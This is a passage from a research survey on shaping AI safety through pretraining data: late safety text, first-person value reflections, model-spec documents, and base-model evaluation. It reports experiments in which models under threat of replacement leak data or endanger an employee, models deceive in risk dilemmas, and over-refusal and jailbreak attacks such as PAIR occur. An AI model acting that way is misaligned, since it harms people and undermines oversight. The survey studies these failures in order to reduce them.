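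These results give limited support to Lu and colleagues' explanation. Their branches were also trained on identical refusals during SFT, so the safety text would have had to change how the model learned those refusals.

### Why the safety text must come last

To separate the effect of timing from that of content, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on 500 million tokens each of DCLM and the safety text, in opposite orders. These are the points of refusal that DPO removed.

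| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then DCLM | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The average loss was about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first. A loss of 36 points is no better than with web text alone, so 500 million tokens of ordinary web pages were enough to undo the benefit.

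This is better evidence about timing than the earlier experiments on when to introduce feedback or rewritten text, because both branches saw the same documents the same number of times. It also raises a practical problem, because Olmo 3's pretraining ended with a long-document stage that could weaken the effect of any safety text placed before it.

In one further control, a single pass through the safety text gave most of the protection, so repetition isn't the main cause. In another, a branch with no extra window lost 37.8 points, more than the 32.2 points lost after web text. Some of the benefit therefore comes from continuing pretraining on almost anything, and the safety text adds the 8.2 points to that.

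### A second model and other preference data

The researchers repeated the comparison on EleutherAI's Pythia 1B at about the same point in training. DPO lowered refusal by 25.3 points in the web-text branch and 10.5 points in the safety-text branch.

After SFT, the web-text branch refused 84.3 percent of harmful requests and the safety-text branch refused 79.6 percent. After DPO, the web-text branch refused 59.0 percent and the safety-text branch 69.1 percent. This looks more like a true reversal than the OLMo result, but it is a weaker test of whether equal models can diverge, because these branches started further apart.

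The difference also appeared after a much shorter DPO run on preferences from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers. The web-text branch lost 9.1 points and the safety-text branch lost 6.8, so the safety text prevented about a quarter of the loss, the same share as with UltraFeedback.

### The effect of dose

Lu and colleagues also added the same 500-million-token windows at later points in OLMo 2's training.

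| Tokens before the window | Size of window relative to earlier training | Average protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The 9.1 points here differ from the 8.2 reported above because the figures here include the overlapping prompts. The middle result has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three seeds, so its true value could be zero.

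The researchers attribute the decline to the smaller relative dose. But there was also less loss of refusals to prevent in the more fully trained model. After DPO, its web-text branch still refused about 85 percent of harmful requests on average, so it lost at most about 15 points, while the early web-text branch lost 32. A more fully trained model may keep its refusals better regardless of what comes last in pretraining.

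They partly addressed this by varying the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. With 50 million tokens, the protection was still clear, but with 5 million it almost disappeared. So the amount of safety text matters at a fixed checkpoint, though this test can't show whether the relative or the absolute amount matters.

If the relative amount of safety text matters, the method scales badly. One percent of Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens is 55 billion, about 250 times the unique text in the safety corpus. A developer would have to generate most of that text. They would also have to give up other uses of the end of pretraining, its most valuable part, because the whole window in these experiments was safety text.

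### Refusal compared with harm

The safety-text branch also kept more refusals that a developer would not want. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless or borderline requests that models often refuse. DPO made both branches refuse fewer of them, but the safety-text branch kept 13.5 points more refusal than the web-text branch. This gap was larger than on any of the three harmful-request tests in the same comparison.

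The check of the phrase-matching rule includes OR-Bench-Hard among its five "harmful refusal" tests. Phrase matching gives an average protection of 9.3 points with OR-Bench-Hard and 8.3 without it. WildGuard's refusal judgments on the same responses give 8.2 and 7.1, respectively. The result therefore doesn't depend on phrase matching, but both methods measure refusal, not harm.

The harmfulness of the responses, as judged by WildGuard, differed at most weakly between the branches, possibly because such small models often neither refuse nor give a usable harmful answer. In that case, the extra refusals would have prevented little harm. The gap might be larger in a stronger model, which could give more dangerous answers once it stopped refusing, but this experiment can't show that.

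The safety-text branch is therefore safer on refusal rate, about equal on measured harm, and worse on over-refusal. No single score is enough to decide which branch to release.

Late safety text doesn't always increase over-refusal. The two Pythia branches refused almost the same share of OR-Bench-Hard requests, 37.8 percent with web text and 37.7 percent with safety text, although the safety-text branch refused 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests. This is the best evidence that late safety text can selectively preserve useful refusals.

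The paper found no reliable effect on other values. For example, the branches ranked differently on sycophancy depending on whether it was measured from answer probabilities with a chat template, from answer probabilities without one, or from answers the model wrote. The paper therefore limits its claim to refusal.

### Mixing later training data into pretraining

Two earlier studies also found that pretraining data can change what survives later training, though neither measured refusal. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 135-million-parameter models on C4, with or without some of the post-training data mixed in. They then post-trained each model on the post-training data until it stopped improving, and fine-tuned it on different data.

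In one version, the post-training data was about music and the final fine-tuning data was about chemistry. Mixing music text into pretraining hardly changed how well the models predicted music text right after post-training. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music text in pretraining predicted it better. As with refusal, testing the models before the final fine-tuning did not show this difference.

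The mixed models had seen more music text in total, so the team ran another test in which every model saw each music document exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Saving all the music text for post-training gave the best results right after that stage, but moving some into pretraining gave better results after the chemistry fine-tuning. A developer therefore has to choose between performance at release and performance after users adapt the model.

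The evidence is less consistent for instruction data at 1 billion parameters. With FLAN, an older instruction dataset, mixing did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the instruction training and learning the new task. Mixing did noticeably improve it with Tulu 3, a newer dataset that includes some safety examples.

Feng and colleagues also examined OLMo 2 7B, where they could not change the pretraining data. They fine-tuned its SFT version on chemistry and measured forgetting on 50,000 of its SFT examples. Among examples that the SFT model predicted equally well, forgetting was about four times lower for those the base model already predicted well than for unfamiliar ones. This is only a correlation, but it extends the pattern to a larger model.

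In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) asked whether adding a specialized dataset to pretraining helps a model learn that subject. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, drawing up to 5 percent of them from a 300-million-token dataset of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned each model on the same dataset. Compared with using the dataset only for fine-tuning, also including it in pretraining lowered the final prediction loss by 2.0 percent for music, 1.5 percent for proofs and 0.8 percent for chemistry.

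Matching a small improvement in loss can take a lot more compute. For music, the mixed model matched the ordinary model's best result, which took 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens. For proofs, it did better than an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters. The mixed models also lost less of their general knowledge during fine-tuning. Replaying general text during fine-tuning helped the ordinary models, but they still did worse than the mixed models.

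### Early exposure and the final window

Both studies recommend early exposure, but they mixed the specialized data into all of pretraining, so the models were still training on it at the end. Their recommendation is therefore compatible with the finding that safety text must come last. Neither team tried showing the data early and then removing it, which is what Lu and colleagues did when they put safety text before web text.

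One result from Baek and colleagues even favors adding data late. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding 1 percent music to the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than any mix they used throughout. One of those mixes was 0.1 percent music for all 200 billion tokens, which gives the same total of 200 million music tokens, counting repeats. They think repeating a small dataset over a long run leads to more overfitting. The safety corpus, at 219 million tokens, is closer in size to their larger sets, and mixing those in throughout kept working well. But they tried the late schedule only with the smaller sets, so their results don't show which schedule would be better for a corpus of that size.

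Feng and colleagues propose a theory of why exposure helps, based on a simple two-layer linear network. Each feature's strength in this network is the product of weights in the two layers. If a feature's strength is zero, its gradient is zero too, so later training can't create it. A model pretrained without music data must therefore learn music by changing features that other subjects also use, and the next round of fine-tuning changes those features back. If pretraining included music, the model has separate features for it that chemistry text doesn't activate, so fine-tuning on chemistry leaves them unchanged.

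For refusal, the theory is that safety text creates separate features, SFT builds refusals on them, and DPO leaves them mostly intact. This fits the main comparison between web text and safety text, but not the order control. Under the theory, web pages that don't activate the safety features should also leave them intact, so safety text should protect refusal even when web text follows it.

Perhaps ordinary web text does activate those features, since Lu and colleagues found some refusal phrases in the DCLM pages. Or the linear network may be too simple to describe what happens in a real model. Lu and colleagues also looked for a mechanism directly, with a single seed. DPO changed the parameters of both branches by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety-text model didn't keep its refusals by changing less. The branches also didn't differ clearly along an activation direction that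 other researchers had linked to refusal.

The optimizer used in the last stage of pretraining can also affect later forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* describes a short midtraining phase on OLMo 2 1B with an optimizer that favors parameters for which small changes raise the loss only a little. This reduced forgetting by 31 percent after post-training on mathematics. Nobody has yet tested whether it would also protect refusal, or whether combining it with safety text would reduce the amount of text needed.

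## Writing an assistant's values into pretraining documents

Late safety text protected a model's refusals but had no reliable effect on its other values. Developers can shape those values by writing them into the pretraining documents. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short comments in the future assistant's voice to about 10 percent of documents. Models that saw the comments throughout pretraining did best on questions about values. Models that saw them only in midtraining resisted jailbreaks at least as well. The advantage on values depended on which answers the models imitated during SFT, and most of it would not have appeared in a trial with smaller models.

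### Comments in the assistant's voice

The researchers used a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and the use of power. They gave a language model, Qwen3.5 35B, the constitution and the first part of a web document, and had it write a first-person reflection on this text, citing any relevant articles. They inserted the reflection into the document where the first part ended.

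The team generated reflections for every document that the SafeLM classifier rated as harmful, and for an equal amount of other text, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only beside harmful content. The 51.4 million reflections average 53 tokens each and make up about 0.55 percent of the training data. Generating them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as pretraining one of the larger models, but a developer could reuse them.

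Each reflection follows a special marker, which later opens the assistant's turn in a chat. The marker works somewhat like the "good" label in conditional training, but the chat format adds it automatically. The model learns to predict the reflection but not the marker. It can't use the reflection when predicting later parts of the document, so it learns the original text as if the reflection weren't there.

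The researchers compared five kinds of pretraining:

- **Unfiltered.** Ordinary text with no reflections.
- **Filtered.** The same text, but the model learns nothing from documents rated as harmful.
- **Throughout.** Reflections appear from the start of pretraining.
- **Midtraining only.** All the reflections appear in the final stage.
- **Both.** The model sees each reflection once during pretraining and again in midtraining.

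They trained every version at two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The "throughout" and "midtraining only" models learned from the same documents and reflections, so comparing them is a cleaner test of timing than the main comparisons by Korbak and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues, in which an earlier start also meant more data. All the models then went through the same SFT on 300,000 short conversations, 10 percent of them with safety prompts, and had no DPO or reinforcement learning.

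### Which variant is best depends on the test

The constitution test has 678 questions, most of them written by Claude Sonnet 5. Each offers four actions that all sound defensible, but only one follows the constitution. In one question, the organizer of a town composting program wants more households to join. The right answer is to show them data on how much waste the program keeps out of landfill. The wrong answers include shaming households that haven't joined and enrolling everyone automatically.

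The small models chose whichever option came first about 95 percent of the time. To cancel this bias, the researchers asked each question four times, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. An option's score is

s(o) = log p₁(o) + log p₂(o) + log p₃(o) + log p₄(o)

where pᵣ(o) is the probability of the letter next to option o in rotation r. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

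A second test, AIRiskDilemmas, uses situations that the training data did not target. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. The score is the share of dilemmas in which the model prefers a risky action, such as deception. The researchers checked the benchmark's risk labels and used only the 42.8 percent they found clearly correct. The original labels produced the same ranking of models.

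The jailbreak score is the average attack success rate over eight sets of harmful requests and attacks. For most sets, an attack counted as successful if any of five sampled answers was harmful. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter models.

| Pretraining | Constitution questions | AI-risk dilemmas | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Best, with "both" | Safest, with "both" | Safer than without reflections |
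| Both | Best, with "throughout" | Safest, with "throughout" | Safest, with "midtraining only" |
| Midtraining only | Little improvement | No improvement | Safest, with "both" |
| Filtered or unfiltered | Lower | Less safe | Least safe |

The model with reflections throughout answered 66.7 percent of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 55.2 percent for the unfiltered model. On the 217 hardest questions, it scored about 18 points higher than the unfiltered model and 14 points higher than the midtraining-only model. In the dilemmas, it chose the risky action 18.2 points less often than the unfiltered model and about 19 points less often than the midtraining-only model, so adding reflections only during midtraining did not reduce risky choices.

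Each variant was trained only once, and the reported confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs. A 2-point variation between runs would still be too small to explain the gaps on the values tests. The midtraining-only model's advantage on jailbreaks is small, so the change in order between the two kinds of test may not count as a rank reversal.

The jailbreak result fits Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text protects refusal best when it comes last. Developers may be able to combine early and late reflections, since the model with both did well on all three tests. But that model was trained on every reflection twice, and at the larger size, both variants with midtraining reflections lost a little general ability.

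The gains on values also have an exception, because the unfiltered model was the least misaligned of the five on dilemmas about accepting human correction. All the value scores come from the probabilities the models assigned to fixed options. The researchers used this method because their models often hedged or refused when they answered freely, so the scores are weak evidence about what the models would do in practice.

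### Saturated jailbreak tests

When the team first released results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, it concluded that reflections throughout pretraining protected against jailbreaks better than reflections only in midtraining. Readers asked for error bars, and one pointed out that most of the difference came from a single set of persuasively worded requests. On that set, the attack success rate was 0 percent for the model with reflections throughout and about 6 percent for the midtraining-only model. The rate was also 0 percent for the unfiltered model, so the test could not show an improvement over it.

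The researchers added error bars, some of which overlapped, and agreed that the tests were close to saturated. The full paper has more tests, including PAIR, in which another model repeatedly revises a prompt to get a harmful answer. At both sizes, the midtraining-only model matched or slightly beat the model with reflections throughout on these tests, so the earlier conclusion seems to have come from tests that were too easy.

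Saturation is still a problem in the full set. On average across the five larger models, two of the eight attacks succeeded on less than 1 percent of prompts, while PAIR succeeded on 45 percent. The stronger attacks therefore account for most of the difference in the average.

### Filtering with an inaccurate classifier

There is little sign that filtering helped. Among the smaller models, the filtered one scored 30 percent on the constitution questions and the unfiltered one 26 percent. With 678 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the early release, the filtered model looked slightly less safe against jailbreaks, but when readers asked about this, the researchers said they could not show it was less safe, only that filtering brought no visible benefit.

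The classifier is one likely reason. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 reassess 975 documents with the highest harm score. It confirmed 2.7 percent as severely harmful and rated 61 percent as benign. The false alarms included source code, domain registration records and chemical safety sheets. The filter therefore removed a lot of harmless text, and the researchers did not measure how much harmful text it missed.

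This makes the comparison weak evidence about what an accurate filter would do. Maini and colleagues used the same classifier as one of two for scoring, so the same doubt applies to their finding that training only on safe text made a model less safe.

### Persona binding

The reflections change the model's alignment prior, but SFT affects how much of that prior the assistant uses. Minder and colleagues use "persona binding" to mean the link between the character a model learns in pretraining and the assistant it becomes in SFT.

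To help form this link, they had Qwen write the SFT answers using the same constitution and a similar first-person style. For comparison, they also trained every model on the same prompts with the original answers from the source datasets.

The matching answers gave better results for every pretraining variant on all three tests. On the dilemmas, the models with reflections throughout pretraining gained far more than the others, and their advantage appeared only with matching answers. The corpora differ by almost 20 points after matching SFT, but a developer who compared them only after ordinary SFT would have seen little reason to add early reflections. The comparison isn't unfair to the unfiltered model, which also did best with matching answers.

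The SFT answers also strongly affected jailbreak success. For the larger model with both early and late reflections, the attack success rate was 39 percent with the original answers and 12 percent with the matching ones. The smaller models' rates ranged from 35.1 to 43.7 percent with the original answers and from 13.9 to 19.4 percent with the matching ones. At that size, changing the answers affected the rate more than changing the pretraining data did.

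Testing the base models would not have revealed the advantage either. Before SFT, the larger model with reflections throughout scored 52.1 percent on the constitution questions and the unfiltered model scored 49.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The gap on the dilemmas grew from 2.8 points before SFT to 18.2 afterward. In the late safety text experiment, a difference also appeared only after further training, but during DPO instead of SFT.

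To test binding more directly, the researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the models prompts that called for that article. Averaged over five articles, the model with reflections throughout cited the article 21 percent as often as it did after full SFT, while the unfiltered model never cited it. Some of the assistant's behavior must therefore come from the reflections. However, the unfiltered model had no way to know the article's number, so the test measures recall of the constitution better than commitment to its values.

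The amount of safety data in SFT mattered less than the match. The models with early reflections stayed ahead on both value tests as the share of safety prompts varied from 0 to 60 percent. More safety prompts reduced jailbreaks, but raising the share above 5 percent brought little further improvement.

### Small models understate the difference

The next table shows how far the model with reflections throughout led two of the others, in percentage points.

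| Test | Lead over midtraining only, 1.7B | Lead over midtraining only, 3B | Lead over unfiltered, 1.7B | Lead over unfiltered, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constitution questions | 9 | about the same | 11 | 11.5 |
| Hard constitution questions | about 7 | 14 | about 6 | about 18 |
| AI-risk dilemmas | about 4 | 19 | 2.2 | 18.2 |

On the dilemmas, a 4-point gap between two single runs could be due to chance if runs vary by 2 points. A developer with only the smaller models would probably have called the two schedules equal and chosen midtraining, since adding reflections to the end of an existing run is easier. On jailbreaks, the smaller models' results did put the schedules in the right order.

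The smaller models may have been too weak for the value tests. On the constitution questions, where guessing gives 25 percent, they scored 37 percent with reflections throughout, 36 percent with both, 30 percent with filtering, 28 percent with midtraining only and 26 percent unfiltered. All five also chose the risky action in 63 to 67 percent of the dilemmas.

The number of parameters may not have caused the change, because the larger models were also trained on five times as many tokens and about five times as many reflections. Two model sizes are too few to show that the advantage keeps growing, but they do show that a small trial can be reliable for one kind of safety test and misleading for another.

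### Values after further training

The researchers also trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Scores on the value tests also fell, but the models with early reflections still scored higher than those without. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the attack success rate back to about 2 percent for every model.

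The test format made the loss of values look larger than it was, because after the chemistry training the models tended to reply in sentences instead of with a letter. The model with reflections throughout scored 40.1 percent on the constitution questions, and the total probability it gave to the four answer letters fell from 0.60 to 0.14. When the researchers supplied the first words of the answer, such as "The best course of action is option", its score rose to between 55 and 57 percent.

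They also removed the activation direction associated with refusal. This made every model easy to jailbreak, and the models with reflections lost the most resistance. But the models with early reflections kept their advantage on values. Refusal and values can therefore respond very differently to the same change, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

### Documents that explain the fine-tuning examples

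In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues (not the team behind the 4chan experiment) tested more directly how documents change what a model learns from later training. They trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a developer's written description of how its assistant should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of the intended behavior.

In a simple demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before that, one copy was trained on documents that explained these preferences as support for affordable products, and the other on documents that explained them as support for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy also preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The fine-tuning examples fit both explanations, so the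 earlier documents determined which one each copy generalized from.

A more realistic test puts the model in charge of a company's email. The model receives information that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were only short conversations, so the test measures how far the training carries over to a new situation. The table gives average rates of harmful action.

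| Model | Starting rate | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. A developer who tested the model after the documents but before the fine-tuning would therefore have underestimated how much the documents helped, as with the reflections.

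The advantage also depends on how much fine-tuning follows. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many examples to reach similar results. But when the examples for Qwen3 included written reasoning, the largest fine-tuning set brought harmful actions close to zero with or without the documents. The documents may have become unnecessary, or the test may have been too easy to show a difference.

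Some models trained on a spec with only rules misread those rules to justify harmful actions, and explaining the values behind the rules can make this less common. Qwen2.5 misread the rules this way in 20 percent of cases with rules alone, 12 percent with more detailed rules, and 2 percent when the spec explained the values behind each rule.

### When later examples conflict with the documents

Li and colleagues' fine-tuning examples all agreed with the spec, but real post-training data is rarely so consistent. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* examines what happens when a few examples contradict the spec. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping company in which AI dispatchers follow a charter for sharing work fairly among crews. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the fair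 choice was also the most profitable.

When the two goals later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit over the charter cut that rate to 13 percent. The same change also reduced how often a model trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the profitable option, from 92 percent of the time to 46 percent.

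The documents' effect also carried over only partly to rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Charter documents raised compliance with those rules from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Replacing the worked examples in the documents with descriptions made the gain smaller, so some of it came from those examples.

The type of post-training also mattered. In another Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. OpenAI similarly found that the effects of misaligned documents tended to disappear after reasoning training. Minder and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so their early reflections have not been tested with other types of post-training.

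Even harmless, unrelated data can remove the effect of documents added late in training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of their value documents disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. These experiments don't show whether values from early pretraining would be equally fragile, because most of them added the documents late and the shipping experiments usually had one training run per setting.

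The shipping experiment also shows how a chat test can miss a failure. One model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and another only 13 percent, but when asked about the charter, they described and endorsed it about equally often. A safety test based on questions about a model's values would have given both about the same score.

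## Prompting and short fine-tuning as tests of a base model

In the last few experiments, many of the differences between corpora appeared only after SFT or DPO. A developer with dozens of candidate checkpoints can't fully post-train each one, but can prompt each base model to act as an assistant or give every checkpoint the same short fine-tune. A good prompt can bring a base model's safety score close to that of a finished chat model, though the score also depends on how well the model follows the prompt's format. Equal fine-tuning makes rankings on ability tests agree much more often, but nobody appears to have shown the same for safety tests.

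### Making an assistant with a prompt

A base model given a bare question often repeats it, adds more questions or supplies background instead of answering. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) solved this with a fixed 1,011-token prompt called URIAL. The prompt first describes a helpful, honest assistant that may decline controversial requests, then gives three example exchanges, and the user's question follows. In one example, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines and suggests going to the authorities. The other two are about renewable energy and questioning a suspect. The model picks up the pattern from the prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

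The researchers gave the models 200 harmful requests and had ChatGPT grade the safety of the answers from 1 to 5.

| Treatment | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain template, no examples | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| URIAL, one example | not reported | 4.88 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.29 | 4.96 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.97 | not reported |
| Official chat model | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The two base models are about equally safe when tested with the plain template, but the larger one is clearly safer when the prompt includes three examples, so the plain template alone misses a difference between them.

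The one-example version contains only the question about renewable energy, so the 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.88 with no example of a refusal in its prompt. Either the written instructions were enough, or the model had already learned from its corpus how assistants refuse. The eight-example version, which includes a second safety example, made the smaller model safer but lowered its helpfulness score from 4.22 to 4.08.

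Lin and colleagues also studied why such a short prompt has so much effect by taking answers from a Llama 2 chat model and checking which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. The largest differences came early in the answers and mostly involved words of style, caution and refusal, such as "However" and "sorry". A prompt that encourages these words therefore replaces part of the training whose effect the developer wants to predict.

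Lin and colleagues suggest using URIAL to monitor checkpoints during pretraining and to compare base models fairly, since finished chat models also differ in their post-training.

### Where prompting falls short of fine-tuning

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench to compare nine base models prompted with URIAL to their official fine-tuned versions. In MT-Bench, a judge model scores the answers to a question and a follow-up out of 10. The prompted model won in two of the nine pairs on the first question and lost in all nine on the follow-up. The prompted GPT-4 base model scored 7.96 on the first question and 5.04 on the follow-up, while the fine-tuned version scored 8.96 and 9.03.

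URIAL's examples contain only one exchange each, which is probably part of the problem. Extending them to two exchanges raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44. A safety test that spreads a harmful request over several messages would probably need similar examples.

The prompted scores also predict the fine-tuned ranking poorly. Nine models form 36 pairs, and the two sets of average scores agree on the order of 22 of them, which gives a Kendall's correlation of

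τ = (22 − 14)/36 ≈ 0.22

This is a harsh test of prompting, because the official versions went through different post-training, which could explain much of the disagreement. It also covers instruction following, and Zhao and colleagues did not report a similar comparison for safety.

Decoding settings matter more for base models than for fine-tuned ones. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. More random sampling made the unprompted base model much worse but barely affected the fine-tuned version. A developer who compares checkpoints at a high temperature may therefore be measuring how sensitive each one is to random sampling.

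The answers in the examples also have to match their questions. With correct examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.95 on the first question. When the researchers paired each example question with the answer to a different one, the score fell to 5.69, below the 6.25 the model scored with no examples.

### What a prompted safety score can hide

Small prompt changes don't always affect safety scores much. Using a different set of three URIAL examples changed Mistral 7B's safety score only from 4.92 to 4.93. But both scores are close to the maximum, and weaker checkpoints, whose scores have more room to move, may be more sensitive to the choice of examples. In the experiment with text about AI systems, by contrast, changing the system prompt reversed the order of two post-trained models.

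Multiple-choice results also depend on the order of the options, which strongly affected the small models in the experiment with first-person reflections. Rotating the options cancels this bias but multiplies the number of runs.

A checkpoint can also look safe because it fails to answer. Take two invented checkpoints and 200 harmful requests.

| Checkpoint | Harmful answers | Refusals | Neither | Attack success rate |
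|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 100 | 30% |
| B | 90 | 100 | 10 | 45% |

A looks safer because half of its responses are rambling, which is neither a harmful answer nor a refusal. Excluding rambling, 60 percent of A's responses are harmful, compared with 47 percent of B's. If SFT taught both models to always answer or refuse and left these proportions unchanged, B would be the safer assistant. Evaluators can detect this problem by counting harmful answers, refusals and rambling separately, and by checking how often each checkpoint answers harmless questions in the same format.

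Refusals can also mislead. A corpus that contains chatbot transcripts or instruction data teaches the model what a refusal looks like, and a chat-formatted prompt can elicit those refusals. The model does refuse, but this may only mean that the checkpoint has already learned some of what post-training teaches. In the late safety text experiment, the corpus with the most refusal phrases was not the one that best protected refusals during DPO.

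### The same fine-tune for every model

Ability tests have a similar problem, because a weaker model can score higher if its training data resembled the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) addressed this by fine-tuning every model on the same training examples from each benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. They used 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each run lasted five epochs on at most 50,000 examples and updated only a small set of parameters. They tried three learning rates for each model and benchmark and kept the best result on held-out examples, for a total of 4,392 runs.

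They then measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. Fine-tuning raised the average Kendall's correlation between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 88 percent afterward. Among mathematics benchmarks, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

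*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning version that needs no training examples. It brought rankings into agreement about as well and was more stable on a reasoning benchmark.

These results are of limited use for choosing a corpus. The smallest of the 61 models has 70 million parameters, so many of the differences between them are very large. After fine-tuning, a single factor that rose with pretraining compute explained 86 percent of the variation in scores. Checkpoints of equal size trained on slightly different corpora differ much less, so their rankings might not agree as closely after equal fine-tuning.

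The test that took the least compute measured how well a base model predicted new text before any fine-tuning. Its results correlated at 0.78 with the models' benchmark ranks after fine-tuning. No equally simple measure is known to predict safety.

*DataDecide* comes closer to a developer's actual decision because its models differ only in corpus, size and random seed. Its small and large models showed 80 percent agreement overall, but agreement varied widely between tests. Magnusson and colleagues could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with very little compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, their predictions were hardly better than guessing until they used partly trained models of the full target size.

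Small experiments were more predictive when researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers. This made several knowledge and coding tests more than 80 percent predictable from 0.01 percent of the target compute. A safety test could compare the probabilities of a refusal and a harmful answer. However, the experiment with first-person reflections already scored its value questions by probability, and most of the difference seen in its larger models still did not appear in the smaller ones.

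Both studies measured abilities only. Neither shows that a short fine-tune, or a small model, puts corpora in the right order for safety.

### Designing a fine-tune for safety

The closest safety equivalent is the three-stage testing that Maini et al. and Sam et al. used in their work on rewriting harmful text. They fine-tuned every model the same way, but they compared only a few models and did not examine whether equal fine-tuning makes different safety tests agree.

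Applying the train-before-test method directly would probably fail. The training examples that match a set of harmful requests are refusals, and training on enough of them would bring every checkpoint's attack success rate close to zero. Refusals made up about 10 percent of Maini and colleagues' instruction data, which was already enough to make their models hard to tell apart.

Leaving refusals out avoids this problem, but the test then measures what the model learned in pretraining rather than how well it responds to safety training. A developer could instead fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of refusals, such as 0, 30, 100 and 300. The curve would show how many examples each checkpoint needs, which is closer to the definition of alignability than any single score.

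The harmless examples also affect the result. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that answer format, statements about the assistant's identity and role-play can each raise or lower safety after fine-tuning on benign data. A fine-tuning recipe could therefore favor one pretraining corpus because the style of its examples matches that corpus.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets, and both models then fulfilled far more harmful requests. Llama was much less harmful when fine-tuned on its own answers to the same questions than when fine-tuned on the human-written answers. They conclude that the new content reduces safety more than the process of fine-tuning does.

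The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but the names it gives are those of the base versions. If the researchers did start from base models, part of the apparent loss of safety could instead come from the models learning to answer questions at all. A model trained on its own rambling output wouldn't learn this, so it would still look safer.

### When the better base model fine-tunes worse

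Even for abilities, a higher base score doesn't guarantee a better fine-tuned model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-1B's pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 percent lower on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2 percent lower on science questions. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three fine-tuning runs. They did not find this reversal in the 7-billion-parameter model, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

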